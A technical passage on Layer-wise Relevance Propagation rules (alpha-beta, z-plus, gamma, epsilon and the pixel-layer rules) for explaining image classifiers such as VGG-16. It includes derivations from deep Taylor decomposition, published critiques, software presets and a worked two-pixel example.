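Even with the repair, relevance changes abruptly when a one-sided neuron becomes two-sided. For contributions of 6, 3 and 0 and a relevance of 2, the repaired rule returns 1.33, 0.67 and 0. If the third contribution becomes −0.001, it returns 2.67, 1.33 and −2. The usual implementation also jumps, from 0 to −2 at the third input. In an example from Gibaru and Nyiri, a hidden neuron switches on and gives the output its first negative contribution. The repaired relevances of the two inputs and the bias jump from 6, 2 and 2 to 22, −16 and 4, while the z-plus relevances change continuously.

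LRPN also allows α and β to vary from neuron to neuron, and LRP-0 is the special case in which they match each neuron's balance of positive and negative contributions (α = 4.5 and β = 3.5 in the example). Another version sets α to the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and gives the remaining share to the inputs with negative contributions, as positive relevance. If the example neuron has activation 2 in a layer whose maximum is 10, its inputs receive 0.27, 0.13 and 1.6. The resulting maps contain no negative relevance for a positive score, but red can mark an input that reduced a neuron's activation.

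### Deriving z-plus from a Taylor expansion

Bach and colleagues chose α and β by judgement. Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive a rule from the function that the network computes, and called their method deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function f near a chosen point x̃ by a linear function:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If x̃ is a root point (f(x̃) = 0), the terms of the sum add up to approximately f(x), and each can serve as the relevance of one input. For a classifier of buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred out. Finding one for a whole deep network is difficult because the search is slow and may fail. Bach and colleagues also warn that it can end at an image that looks the same as the original.

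Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. The derivation of z-plus has four steps:

1. Assume that the relevance of neuron j is its activation times a positive constant, Rⱼ = aⱼ · cⱼ. While the neuron is on, its relevance is then a linear function of its inputs.
2. Choose the root point by shrinking all inputs with positive weights by a common factor until the neuron's activation reaches zero. Leave the other inputs unchanged.
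3. Multiply the change in each input by its weight and by cⱼ. An input with a positive weight gets (zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ, and the others get zero because they did not change.
4. Add up what each lower neuron receives. Its relevance is again its activation times a positive factor, cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ / zⱼ⁺, where wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise. Treat this factor as constant and repeat the steps one layer down.

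The example neuron has activations 2, 3 and 7 and weights 3, 1 and −1. For its input sum to fall from 2 to 0, the positive contributions must fall from 9 to 7, so the first two activations shrink to 7/9 of their values, 1.56 and 2.33. Multiplying the changes of 0.44 and 0.67 by the weights gives 1.33 and 0.67, which are the z-plus shares.

Step 4 is an approximation. Samek and colleagues justify it by noting that cᵢ depends only weakly on aᵢ, because two nested sums dilute the influence of aᵢ. Step 2 requires every bias to be zero or negative, because a neuron with a positive bias might stay active even with all its positive contributions removed. For networks that already have positive biases, Montavon and colleagues treat each of those biases as an extra neuron that can receive relevance.

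Pixels need a different root point because their values can be negative. Montavon and colleagues move each pixel towards its lowest possible value if its weight is positive and towards its highest if its weight is negative. The resulting zᴮ rule gives pixel i a share of relevance proportional to zᵢⱼ − lᵢ · wᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢ · wᵢⱼ⁻, where lᵢ and hᵢ are the lowest and highest values and wᵢⱼ⁻ is the negative part of the weight. This expression is never negative. A dark pixel with a negative weight can receive positive relevance because a brighter pixel would have lowered the activation.

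### The choice of root point

A neuron with several inputs has many root points, and each gives its own division of the relevance. For the example neuron:

| Root point | How to reach it | Relevance of the inputs | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56, 2.33, 7 | Shrink inputs with positive weights | 1.33, 0.67, 0 | z-plus |
| 0, 0, 0 | Shrink all inputs | 6, 3, −7 | LRP-0 |
| 1.45, 2.82, 7.18 | Take the nearest root | 1.64, 0.18, 0.18 | w² rule |
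| 1.11, 1.67, 5 | Lower both sides to 5 | 2.67, 1.33, −2 | α = 2, β = 1 |

All four expansions are exact for this neuron, so the Taylor formula alone is no reason to prefer z-plus. The last root point isn't always available. For example, with contributions of 6, 3 and −1, the positive contributions total 9 and would have to fall by 16, which requires negative activations.

Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring a map to conserve the score and to contain no negative relevance. They state that the second requirement assumes a model without contradictory evidence. The absence of blue in a z-plus map is therefore assumed in the derivation, and readers cannot use it to judge whether anything in the photograph lowered the castle score. The two requirements together still allow useless maps. The 2015 paper gives two examples, one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and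 one that puts all of it on the first pixel.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, raise a more basic objection. A first-order expansion can be badly wrong if its root point lies outside the region around the input in which no ReLU switches. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge this region. The z-plus derivation does not guarantee that the root point lies inside it. Lowering the first two activations to 1.56 and 2.33 also changes the other neurons they feed, which may change the supposedly constant cⱼ.

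They tested this on a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root points of four rules, including LRP-0 and z-plus. Under every rule, some gradients differed, so some root points lay in another region. Some root points produced the same network output as the original input, so the difference between the two points could not account for the output. One untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but the test does not measure the size of the error in a trained classifier.

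Sixt and Landgraf then consider the case where all root points are valid. If the root points stay fixed while the input varies within its region, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root point. With a root point at zero, this is Gradient×Input, and deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to avoid the noise of that method. If the root points move with the input, as they do for z-plus, their own derivatives enter the expansion of the next layer down. The theory places no limit on these derivatives, so one can justify any map by choosing suitable root points. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory cannot establish that a map is correct. They connect this with the finding in *When Explanations Lie*, by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, that maps from several such methods do not depend on the later layers' weights.

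Montavon and colleagues had conceded part of this in 2015, when they wrote that nobody can list every property of a meaningful map in practice and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest. This answers the complaint that the theory is not unique, but not the complaint that its approximation fails. Despite both complaints, the theory still has a more modest use. For a single neuron, the root point determines exactly which comparison a rule makes. The z-plus rule, for example, compares the neuron with one whose supporting inputs were weaker and whose opposing inputs were the same. This gives each share at one neuron a clear meaning, but it doesn't give one to the sum of many shares at a pixel.

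Gibaru and Nyiri propose a different foundation that needs no root points. They start from a reference, a set of numbers that specifies the proportions in which relevance should flow into each neuron's inputs. They prove that exactly one flow conserves the score and most closely matches these proportions, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Taking the signed contributions as the reference gives LRP-0, and taking only the positive ones gives z-plus. The choice of reference therefore determines the map, but Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem does not determine which reference to choose or guarantee that the map is faithful.

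## The gamma rule and its combination with epsilon

The alpha-beta rule limits the effect of cancellation, but it sends the same proportion of negative relevance through every neuron that has contributions of both signs. The gamma rule also limits cancellation, and it lets the proportion depend on how strongly a neuron's inputs opposed each other. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) published it in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview that also recommends different rules for different parts of a network. The rule is

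Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢ · (wᵢⱼ + γ · wᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ · (wₖⱼ + γ · wₖⱼ⁺) ] · Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight wᵢⱼ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and k runs over all inputs of neuron j. The rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ and then applies LRP-0 to the altered weights. The denominator also includes the bias, which the rule also multiplies by 1 + γ if it is positive.

With γ = 0.25, the contributions 6, 3 and −7 of the three-input neuron become 7.5, 3.75 and −7, which add up to 4.25. A relevance of 2 then splits into 3.53, 1.76 and −3.29. Other values of gamma give:

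| γ | Input with +6 | Input with +3 | Input with −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 6 | 3 | −7 |
| 0.25 | 3.53 | 1.76 | −3.29 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | −1.27 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.72 | −0.15 |
| Infinite (z-plus) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 2. As gamma grows, the enlarged positive contributions dominate the denominator and the rule approaches z-plus, if no activation is negative. This happens slowly, and gamma has to be about 78 for the third input's share to shrink to 1% of the neuron's relevance. At the common setting of 0.25, the rule still passes on a good deal of negative relevance.

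### How gamma limits cancellation

Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and N the absolute value of the sum of its negative ones. For each unit of the neuron's relevance, the gamma rule assigns (1 + γ)P / ((1 + γ)P − N) to the inputs with positive contributions and −N / ((1 + γ)P − N) to those with negative contributions. A ReLU neuron is active only if P is larger than N, so the denominator is always larger than γP. The positive share is therefore less than (1 + γ)/γ, and the negative share is less than 1/γ in magnitude. With γ = 0.25 these limits are 5 and 4, however closely the contributions cancel, whereas LRP-0 has no such limits.

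An epsilon of 1 made little difference to the neuron with contributions 60, 50 and −90, but under the gamma rule the neuron passes on 1.58, 1.32 and −1.89 for each unit of relevance. Gamma changes the balance between positive and negative contributions, whereas epsilon changes the size of their sum.

The gamma rule is in effect an alpha-beta rule that calculates alpha and beta separately for each neuron. In the three-input neuron, γ = 0.25 corresponds to α = 2.65 and β = 1.65. If the third contribution is −0.1 instead of −7, the same γ corresponds to α = 1.01 and β = 0.01. The third input then receives −0.02, compared with −2 under the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. The gamma rule also works for a neuron with only positive contributions, because the denominator is still well defined. With contributions 6, 3 and 1 and a relevance of 2, it returns 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

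Gamma also removes the jump that LRP-0 makes when a ReLU switches on. In the earlier example, LRP-0 gave 6.01, 3 and −9 to the inputs of a neuron that had only just become active. With γ = 0.25, the same inputs receive 0.03, 0.02 and −0.04. Near the switching point, the neuron's relevance approaches zero but the denominator does not, so the inputs' shares shrink smoothly to zero.

Samek and colleagues justify the rule with deep Taylor decomposition. The root point is found by shrinking all the inputs together until the neuron switches off, with positively weighted inputs shrinking 1 + γ times as fast as the others. For the three-input neuron, the activations fall from 2, 3 and 7 to 0.82, 1.24 and 3.71. They argue that this point is relatively close to the actual input, so comparing the two brings in fewer irrelevant factors than using the all-zero root point of LRP-0. In this example, it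 is about half as far from the input as the all-zero point, though the z-plus root point is closer still. Sixt and Landgraf's objections to the theory also apply to this root point.

### Negative input sums and negative activations

All of these guarantees require a positive input sum, and the output neuron of an unlikely class may not have one. In the earlier example, such a neuron had contributions 3, 1 and −6 and a logit of −2. With γ = 0.25, the altered contributions add up to −1, and the shares are 7.5, 2.5 and −12, which are 2 to 2.5 times as large as under LRP-0. With γ = 0.5, the denominator is zero, so the shares are undefined. With γ = 1, the denominator is positive and the shares are −6, −2 and 6, so every sign is reversed.

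Negative activations cause a different problem. The formula enlarges positive weights, but a positive weight makes a positive contribution only if the activation is also positive. Suppose a neuron has activations 4, −2 and −3 with weights 1, −3 and 2. Its contributions are 4, 6 and −6, and its input sum and relevance are both 4. With γ = 1, the formula doubles the first and third weights, so the contributions become 8, 6 and −12. Doubling the only negative contribution lowers the sum to 2, so the inputs receive relevances of 16, 12 and −24.

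The software package Zennit therefore implements a generalised rule, which selects by the sign of the contribution instead of the weight:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (zᵢⱼ + γ · zᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ + γ · zₖⱼ⁺) ] · Rⱼ if zⱼ is positive

If zⱼ is negative, the rule enlarges the negative contributions instead, so the denominator keeps the sign of the input sum. The neuron with negative activations now returns 2.29, 3.43 and −1.71, and the output neuron with logit −2 returns 0.75, 0.25 and −3, with the same signs as under LRP-0. For active ReLU neurons with non-negative inputs, the two versions give the same result. The distinction matters for networks such as ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose GELU activations can be negative, and for the input pixels.

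### Which rule goes where in VGG-16

LRP-0 gives noisy maps when applied to a whole deep network. Samek and colleagues describe epsilon maps as sparser and z-plus maps as somewhat unselective on typical image classifiers. A uniform gamma rule lies between LRP-0 and z-plus, and a single value of gamma sets the compromise for all layers.

The 2019 overview instead recommends a composite. Montavon's tutorial, which accompanies the overview, contains the exact settings for VGG-16:

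| Part of the network | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | LRP-0 | none |
| Upper six convolutional layers | Epsilon | 0.25 times the layer's typical input sum |
| Next six convolutional layers | Gamma | γ = 0.25 |
| First convolutional layer | zᴮ | lowest and highest pixel values |

The code applies gamma to layers 1 to 16, but it numbers them from zero and counts each ReLU and pooling step as a layer. Those 16 steps include only six convolutions and end at the third pooling layer, where the grid has shrunk from 224 by 224 to 28 by 28.

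The typical input sum is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared value. Tying epsilon to it solves the scale problem of a fixed epsilon. A neuron whose input sum equals the root mean square passes on 80% of its relevance, and one whose input sum is a tenth as large passes on 29%. The code also applies this epsilon in the two pooling layers of the upper half. A path on which all eight input sums equal the root mean square therefore keeps only 17% of its relevance, so we should not expect the relevance values of the pixels in the castle map to add up to 11.029.

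Anders and colleagues summarise the overview's reasons for this order. The top of the network has few neurons for its many classes, so a single neuron is likely to mix several concepts. LRP-0 handles this because it stays close to the function the network computes. If a neuron responds to both towers and traffic lights, for example, LRP-0 follows that neuron's actual effect on the castle score. Shattered gradients are a smaller problem here because the rule covers only three layers.

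In the middle of the network, stacked layers and weights shared across positions produce spurious relevance, and the epsilon rule filters out much of it. The argument for using gamma in the lower layers is that a concept such as a window rarely depends on one pixel. The gamma rule spreads relevance over the whole feature, which makes the map easier to read. Samek and colleagues add that the positive or negative effect of a single pixel can be difficult to identify, so assigning relevance to a group of pixels is more practical.

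This last reason is partly about legibility. Many lower neurons detect edges by weighing one side positively and the other negatively. An edge detector with contributions 5 and −4 and a relevance of 1 passes back 5 and −4 under LRP-0, but 2.78 and −1.78 with γ = 0.25. The smaller values make the heatmap easier to read, but the network did subtract the full 4. Several experiments with photographs have tested whether the gamma rule also locates the evidence better.

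Recent descriptions differ on where gamma belongs. Anders and colleagues place it in convolutional layers "close to the output", although the reason they give concerns concepts in the lower layers. The tutorial code confirms the lower placement, with gamma starting directly above the pixel layer and stopping halfway up the convolutional part. Samek and colleagues also place gamma lower, using epsilon in the fully connected and topmost convolutional layers and gamma or alpha-beta below them.

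These reasons do not determine the values of gamma and epsilon, however. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the same tutorial sets both gamma and the relative epsilon to 0.1. Samek and colleagues warn that other architectures and tasks may need other rules. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with z-plus in every hidden layer, because it has no parameter to choose. They suggest tuning the rules only if the task offers an objective measure of quality.

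Montavon also plots the relevance at four depths of the castle pass, on grids of 7 by 7, 28 by 28, 56 by 56 and 224 by 224. The explanation becomes finer at each step. The upper layers determine roughly which regions count for or against the castle, and the lower ones determine which details within a region receive the relevance.

### Software presets

Zennit offers several composites under fixed names, and many studies report only the name. The main ones assign rules by layer type:

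| Preset | Fully connected layers | Convolutional layers | First layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonGammaBox | Epsilon | Gamma | zᴮ |
| EpsilonPlus | Epsilon | z-plus | z-plus |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | Epsilon | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 2, β = 1 |

The last two also exist in versions called EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat, which use the flat rule in the first layer.

EpsilonGammaBox differs slightly from the recipe in the 2019 overview, which Anders and colleagues cite for it. In VGG-16, it applies gamma to twelve convolutional layers instead of six and does not use a large epsilon to filter relevance in the upper convolutional layers. Zennit's default epsilon is 0.000001, so the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers is practically LRP-0. A map made with this preset can therefore differ from Montavon's even though both use γ = 0.25.

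In EpsilonPlus, the fully connected layers determine the signs in the map. They can give a region of the 7 by 7 grid negative relevance, for instance because a street sign there lowered the castle score. In the convolutional layers, z-plus passes on each neuron's relevance with its sign unchanged, so positive and negative relevance can only mix or cancel. The map can therefore contain blue areas, which a uniform z-plus map of a positive score cannot, but they tend to be broad. EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 creates new negative relevance at every convolutional neuron with contributions of both signs. This adds fine blue detail next to the red, often along edges, and much of that detail comes from the fixed beta. EpsilonGammaBox also creates negative relevance in the convolutional layers, but the amount depends on how strongly negative contributions oppose positive ones at each neuron.

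The same preset can also have different parameters. Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* runs EpsilonGammaBox with the default values, then with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and then with an epsilon that scales with the size of the layer's values.

Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts a layer's input sums with values learned in training, need one more step. Zennit can merge this operation into the preceding convolution before the backward pass, so that the rules apply to one weighted sum instead of two successive operations. Anders and colleagues recommend the merger because LRP can give different maps for two implementations of the same function. With the gamma rule, for example, if the learned scaling factor is negative, it reverses which inputs support the final value, and applying the rule to the convolution alone strengthens the wrong ones. The same tutorial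 shows a variant that ignores batch normalisation, so a study of such a network should state which treatment it used.

### Rules for the pixel layer

The first layer needs its own rule because its inputs are pixel values, not activations. After the usual mean subtraction and rescaling, the red channel in Montavon's code runs from −2.12 to 2.25. A pixel with exactly average red has the value 0. Any rule that multiplies by the pixel value therefore gives it no relevance, even if it is in the middle of the castle wall.

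The zᴮ rule, also called the box or bounded-input rule, avoids this by comparing each pixel with its lowest or highest possible value. If the average-red pixel has weight 1, its share is proportional to 2.12, its distance from the lowest value. If the weight is −1, the share is proportional to 2.25, its distance from the highest value. A pixel with a positive weight gets nothing only if it has the lowest possible value. The user has to supply the bounds in the units of the network's input. With 0 and 1 instead of −2.12 and 2.25, the shares could become negative and the rule would no longer be justified.

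The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, regardless of pixel values and weights. A neuron in VGG-16's first layer receives a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so each of the 27 values gets 1/27 of its relevance. After the usual sum over colours, the flat map is the relevance of the first hidden layer blurred over 3 by 3 pixels, except at the edges of the image. It shows which patches the relevant neurons responded to, but not which pixels in each patch caused the response. Researchers also apply the flat rule to several of the lowest layers to coarsen a map. According to Anders and colleagues, this can make maps comparable between networks whose first layers have filters of different sizes.

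A third option, the w² rule, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and suits inputs without fixed bounds. The flat rule is the special case where all weights are equal.

When a neuron has positive relevance, none of these three rules passes a negative share to its inputs. The negative relevance shown in blue on the traffic sign in Montavon's castle map must therefore come from layers above the first one. The pixel rule affects the texture of the blue area and can make a dark or average-coloured part of the sign visible.

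### Two meanings of "gamma plus epsilon"

Combining gamma with epsilon can mean using a composite, with gamma in some layers and epsilon in others, or using one rule with both constants in the same layer. The combined rule enlarges the positive weights and then adds ε to the denominator. Montavon's tutorial and Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*, which describes an LRP package for the Julia programming language, both present LRP-0, epsilon and gamma as special cases of this rule.

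For the three-input neuron with γ = 0.25 and ε = 1, the denominator is 4.25 + 1 = 5.25, and a relevance of 2 becomes 2.86, 1.43 and −2.67. These shares add up to 1.62, compared with 1.33 for the same epsilon without gamma, where epsilon made up more of the smaller denominator. The two constants therefore interact when they share a layer. In a composite they act on different neurons, and changing gamma near the pixels does not affect relevance in the upper layers.

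Zennit's gamma rule always includes a stabiliser, by default 0.000001, which only prevents division by zero, so every gamma map from this package technically uses epsilon too. The description "LRP with γ = 0.25 and ε = 0.25" could refer to Montavon's composite, in which ε is 0.25 times the typical input sum, to EpsilonGammaBox with a fixed epsilon of 0.25 in the fully connected layers, or to the combined rule in every layer. To make the map reproducible, a paper has to list the rule for each group of layers, state whether epsilon is absolute or relative, and specify the pixel rule and the treatment of pooling.

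## Why one network gives different positive and negative maps

The rules differ in how they balance a neuron's positive and negative contributions, and one number per neuron, A, describes that balance. For an active neuron, let P again be the sum of the positive contributions and N the size of the sum of the negative ones, with the bias counted on the side that matches its sign. The input sum is then P − N. For each unit of the neuron's relevance, LRP-0 gives A = P / (P − N) to the positive side and −N / (P − N) to the negative side. These two shares add up to 1, so the negative share equals −(A − 1).

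The gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus rules have the same form with a different A. If the neuron has relevance R, an input with contribution +z receives A · (z / P) · R, and an input with contribution −z receives −(A − 1) · (z / N) · R. For the three-input neuron with contributions 6, 3 and −7, P is 9 and N is 7:

| Rule | A | Three-input neuron | Upper limit for an active ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | P / (P − N) | 4.5 | None |
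| Gamma | (1 + γ)P / ((1 + γ)P − N) | 2.65 with γ = 0.25 | (1 + γ) / γ, here 5 |
| Alpha-beta | α | 2 with α = 2 | α |
| z-plus | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under LRP-0 and gamma, A depends only on the ratio of N to P. When the negative contributions cancel half of the positive ones, LRP-0 has A = 2, the same as the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. That alpha-beta rule creates more negative relevance than LRP-0 when less than half is cancelled, and less when more than half is cancelled. The gamma rule with γ = 1 always has A below 2 at an active neuron, so it creates less negative relevance there than that alpha-beta rule.

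Under the epsilon rule, the factors are P / (P − N + ε) and −N / (P − N + ε). These are the LRP-0 factors multiplied by the fraction of relevance that the neuron passes on to its inputs. With ε = 1, the three-input neuron has factors of 3 and −2.33, compared with 4.5 and −3.5 under LRP-0.

The limits in the table hold only if the bias counts as a contribution. Suppose a neuron has contributions 3 and −7 and a bias of +6. These sum to 2, so the neuron is active. If P includes the bias, it is 9, and the shares are the same as for the three-input neuron, with the bias taking the first input's share. Without the bias, P is 3, which is smaller than N. The gamma denominator with γ = 0.25 is then 3.75 − 7 = −3.25, and the shares have the wrong signs.

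Conservation holds for every value of A, since A − (A − 1) is always 1, so checking that relevance adds up to the score cannot show whether a rule has produced too much or too little blue. Conservation holds even when A is below 1, which gives positive relevance to inputs with negative contributions. An example is the absolute-value split that Bach and colleagues rejected, where A = P / (P + N), or 0.56 for the three-input neuron.

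### Amplification over layers

One unit of relevance leaves a neuron as A units of positive and A − 1 units of negative relevance, an absolute total of 2A − 1. If nothing cancels, each layer multiplies the absolute total by 2A − 1, so after L layers with the same A it is (2A − 1)ᴸ. The net total is still 1, so the positive part is ((2A − 1)ᴸ + 1) / 2 and the negative part is ((2A − 1)ᴸ − 1) / 2.

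If every neuron in five layers had the balance of the three-input neuron, one unit of relevance would grow as follows:

| Rule | 2A − 1 | Absolute total after five layers |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 8 | 32,768 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 4.29 | 1,460 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3 | 243 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.27 | 61 |
| z-plus | 1 | 1 |

The LRP-0 total stays finite in a ReLU network because a neuron with a very large A is barely active and holds little relevance. The size of the network's weights limits the total. For the alpha-beta rule, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) proved in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that the limit depends only on β and the number of layers. Their upper bound on the positive relevance after t layers is 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ per unit of relevance at the output. With β = 1 and 16 layers, this is about 2 billion, compared with 21.5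 million from the formula above. Their bound is larger because their proof rounds up at each layer.

Real maps stay far below either limit because each pixel feeds many neurons, and most of the positive and negative relevance it receives from them cancels. In the averages that Gibaru and Nyiri report for VGG-16 with α = 2 and β = 1, the pixels hold 68% of the logit, and a fifth of their relevance is negative. The net relevance is therefore 60% of the absolute total, which gives a rough estimate of 1.1 times the logit for the absolute total. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, however, the same rule amplified the absolute total to 21 times the logit in the median photograph.

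Amplification also makes a map less stable. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues averaged the relevance maps of 25 noisy copies and compared the result with the average from another 25. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network with skip connections, the typical distance between the two averages was 6.5 times as large with β = 1 as with β = 0. It was 3.3 times as large on EfficientNet-V2-S and 7.3 times as large on the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. Part of this difference comes from scale, because larger relevances also differ by larger amounts. When they rescaled the averages to equal length, the distances were still a little more than twice as large with β = 1.

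They also tested the gamma rule with γ = 100 and γ = 1,000, far above the 0.25 in Montavon's VGG-16 composite. With γ = 1,000, A is at most 1.001 at an active ReLU neuron, so the rule is nearly identical to z-plus. On ResNet-50, the distances were within about 2% of those for z-plus, but on Swin-V2-Tiny they were 11 times as large. This is probably because Swin-V2-Tiny has negative activations, so N can be much larger than P and the limit on A no longer applies.

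The supplement to the conference version, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026), shows two Swin maps, one with γ = 10 as an example of a value that is too low and one with γ = 1,000 as an example of an appropriate value. A gamma that suits one network can therefore be off by a factor of thousands for another.

### A network with two pixels

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how these factors turn into different maps. It has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both with value 1, and two hidden neurons:

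h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂) = 2

score = 3h₁ − h₂ = 1

If the class is "castle", h₁ might respond to towers and raise the class score, while h₂ responds to street signs and lowers it. Pixel x₁ excites h₁ and inhibits h₂, and x₂ does the reverse. Each pixel's relevance is the sum over its two paths from the score, one through each neuron.

Under LRP-0, each hidden unit's relevance is its contribution to the score, which is 3 for h₁ and −2 for h₂. Pixels x₁ and x₂ contribute 3 and −2 to h₁, with a sum of 1, so its relevance of 3 becomes 9 for x₁ and −6 for x₂. They contribute −1 and 3 to h₂, with a sum of 2, so its relevance of −2 becomes 1 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. The total relevance is 10 for x₁ and −9 for x₂.

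With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ receives 2 and h₂ receives −1. Each neuron again multiplies its relevance by 2 for the input that excited it and by −1 for the input that inhibited it. From h₁, x₁ gets 4 and x₂ gets −2. From h₂, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets −2. The totals are 5 for x₁ and −4 for x₂, and their absolute values add up to 9. This is 3², the most the rule can produce in two layers, because the two contributions to each pixel have the same sign and don't cancel.

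With γ = 1, the gamma rule doubles each positive contribution. At the output, 3 and −2 become 6 and −2, so h₁ receives 6/4 = 1.5 and h₂ receives −2/4 = −0.5. The contributions to h₁ become 6 and −2, and those to h₂ become −1 and 6. Pixel x₁ gets 2.25 from h₁ and 0.1 from h₂, and pixel x₂ gets −0.75 from h₁ and −0.6 from h₂.

The remaining rules follow in the same way. The last row of the table is a composite, with LRP-0 at the output and z-plus below it:

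| Rule | x₁ via h₁ | x₁ via h₂ | x₂ via h₁ | x₂ via h₂ | Map (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 9 | 1 | −6 | −3 | 10, −9 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.25 | 0.33 | −1.5 | −1 | 2.58, −2.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.25 | 0.1 | −0.75 | −0.6 | 2.35, −1.35 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 5, −4 |
| z-plus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| LRP-0, then z-plus | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3, −2 |

All the maps except the epsilon map add up to the score of 1. When the maps are divided, as usual, by their largest absolute values, x₁ is equally red in all six. x₂ is blue, with values from −0.97 under epsilon and −0.9 under LRP-0 to −0.57 under gamma, except under z-plus, where the blue disappears. The epsilon and LRP-0 maps look almost the same, although the epsilon map has lost 92% of the score.

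We can check what each pixel does by setting it to 0. Without x₁, the tower neuron switches off and the score falls from 1 to −3. Without x₂, the sign neuron switches off, the tower neuron gets stronger, and the score rises to 9. The signs in every map except z-plus agree with this test. However, every map gives x₁ the larger relevance, even though removing x₂ changes the score by 8 and removing x₁ changes it by only 4. Any map that conserves a positive score and shows x₁ in red and x₂ in blue must do this, because the red has to outweigh the blue for the total to be positive.

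### What a blue pixel can mean

In the LRP-0 map, x₂ is blue because it inhibits the tower neuron, which supports the class (contributing −6), and excites the neuron that opposes the class (contributing −3). The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules keep both paths but weight them differently. Inhibition of the tower neuron accounts for two thirds of x₂'s negative relevance under LRP-0, and half under the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1.

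In the composite, negative relevance comes only from the excitation of h₂. LRP-0 at the output gives h₂ negative relevance, and z-plus passes it to the pixel that excited h₂. Because z-plus ignores negative contributions, the map does not show the inhibition of h₁. If the score were 3h₁ alone, LRP-0 would return 9 for x₁ and −6 for x₂, while the composite would return 3 and 0. The composite map would therefore show x₂ as white, although setting x₂ to 0 would raise the score from 3 to 9.

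Under LRP-0, the positive relevance (red) of x₁ also comes from two sources. x₁ receives 9 for exciting the tower neuron and 1 for inhibiting the sign neuron. The composite again drops the relevance from inhibition.

In a deeper network where every layer uses LRP-0, a path carries negative relevance if an odd number of its contributions are negative. The same is true of the gamma rule and of alpha-beta with β above 0, provided the score is positive. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so a path can have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns of positive and negative contributions, half of which make it negative. Under z-plus, only the pattern with no negative contributions carries relevance. A composite with LRP-0 in the three fully connected layers and z-plus in the 13 convolutional layers keeps eight patterns, four of them negative. A blue pixel in such a map excited, through positive contributions only,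 a feature that contributed negatively to the class score through the top three layers.

Whether a pixel excites or inhibits a neuron depends on the pixel's value as well as the weight. After mean subtraction, a dark pixel has a negative value, so under LRP-0 it inhibits a neuron it is connected to by a positive weight. A pixel can therefore be blue because it is darker than average where a brighter pixel would have supported the castle class. The special rules for the pixel layer prevent pixels from turning blue for this reason.

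A pixel's final colour also combines paths whose signs may differ, so two rules can give the same pixel opposite signs even when each path has the same sign under both rules. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes a method that delays this combination by rewriting each layer as a positive and a negative stream with only non-negative weights. The backward pass produces separate relevances for the two streams, which the method combines at the end if the user wants a single map.

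Some papers use "negative relevance" in a different sense. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) uses the term for the part of the alpha-beta rule that β multiplies. In the two-pixel network, x₁ receives +1 from that part through h₂, because the relevance of h₂ was already negative. That +1 would count as "negative relevance" in that paper's sense, although it makes the pixel redder.

### A rule as a choice of reference

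Gibaru and Nyiri put all these maps in one framework with a theorem that derives each rule from a reference. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections that is conserved at every hidden neuron, like electric current at a junction of wires. Many flows satisfy this constraint. In the two-pixel network, the hidden neurons can receive 3 and −2, 2 and −1, or 1 and 0, and each neuron can divide its share in many ways.

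Each rule selects one of these flows through its reference. LRP-0 uses the signed contributions as its reference, and z-plus uses only the positive ones. Alpha-beta uses α times a positive contribution's fraction of P, or −β times a negative contribution's fraction of N. The gamma rule uses the signed contributions, with the positive ones multiplied by 1 + γ.

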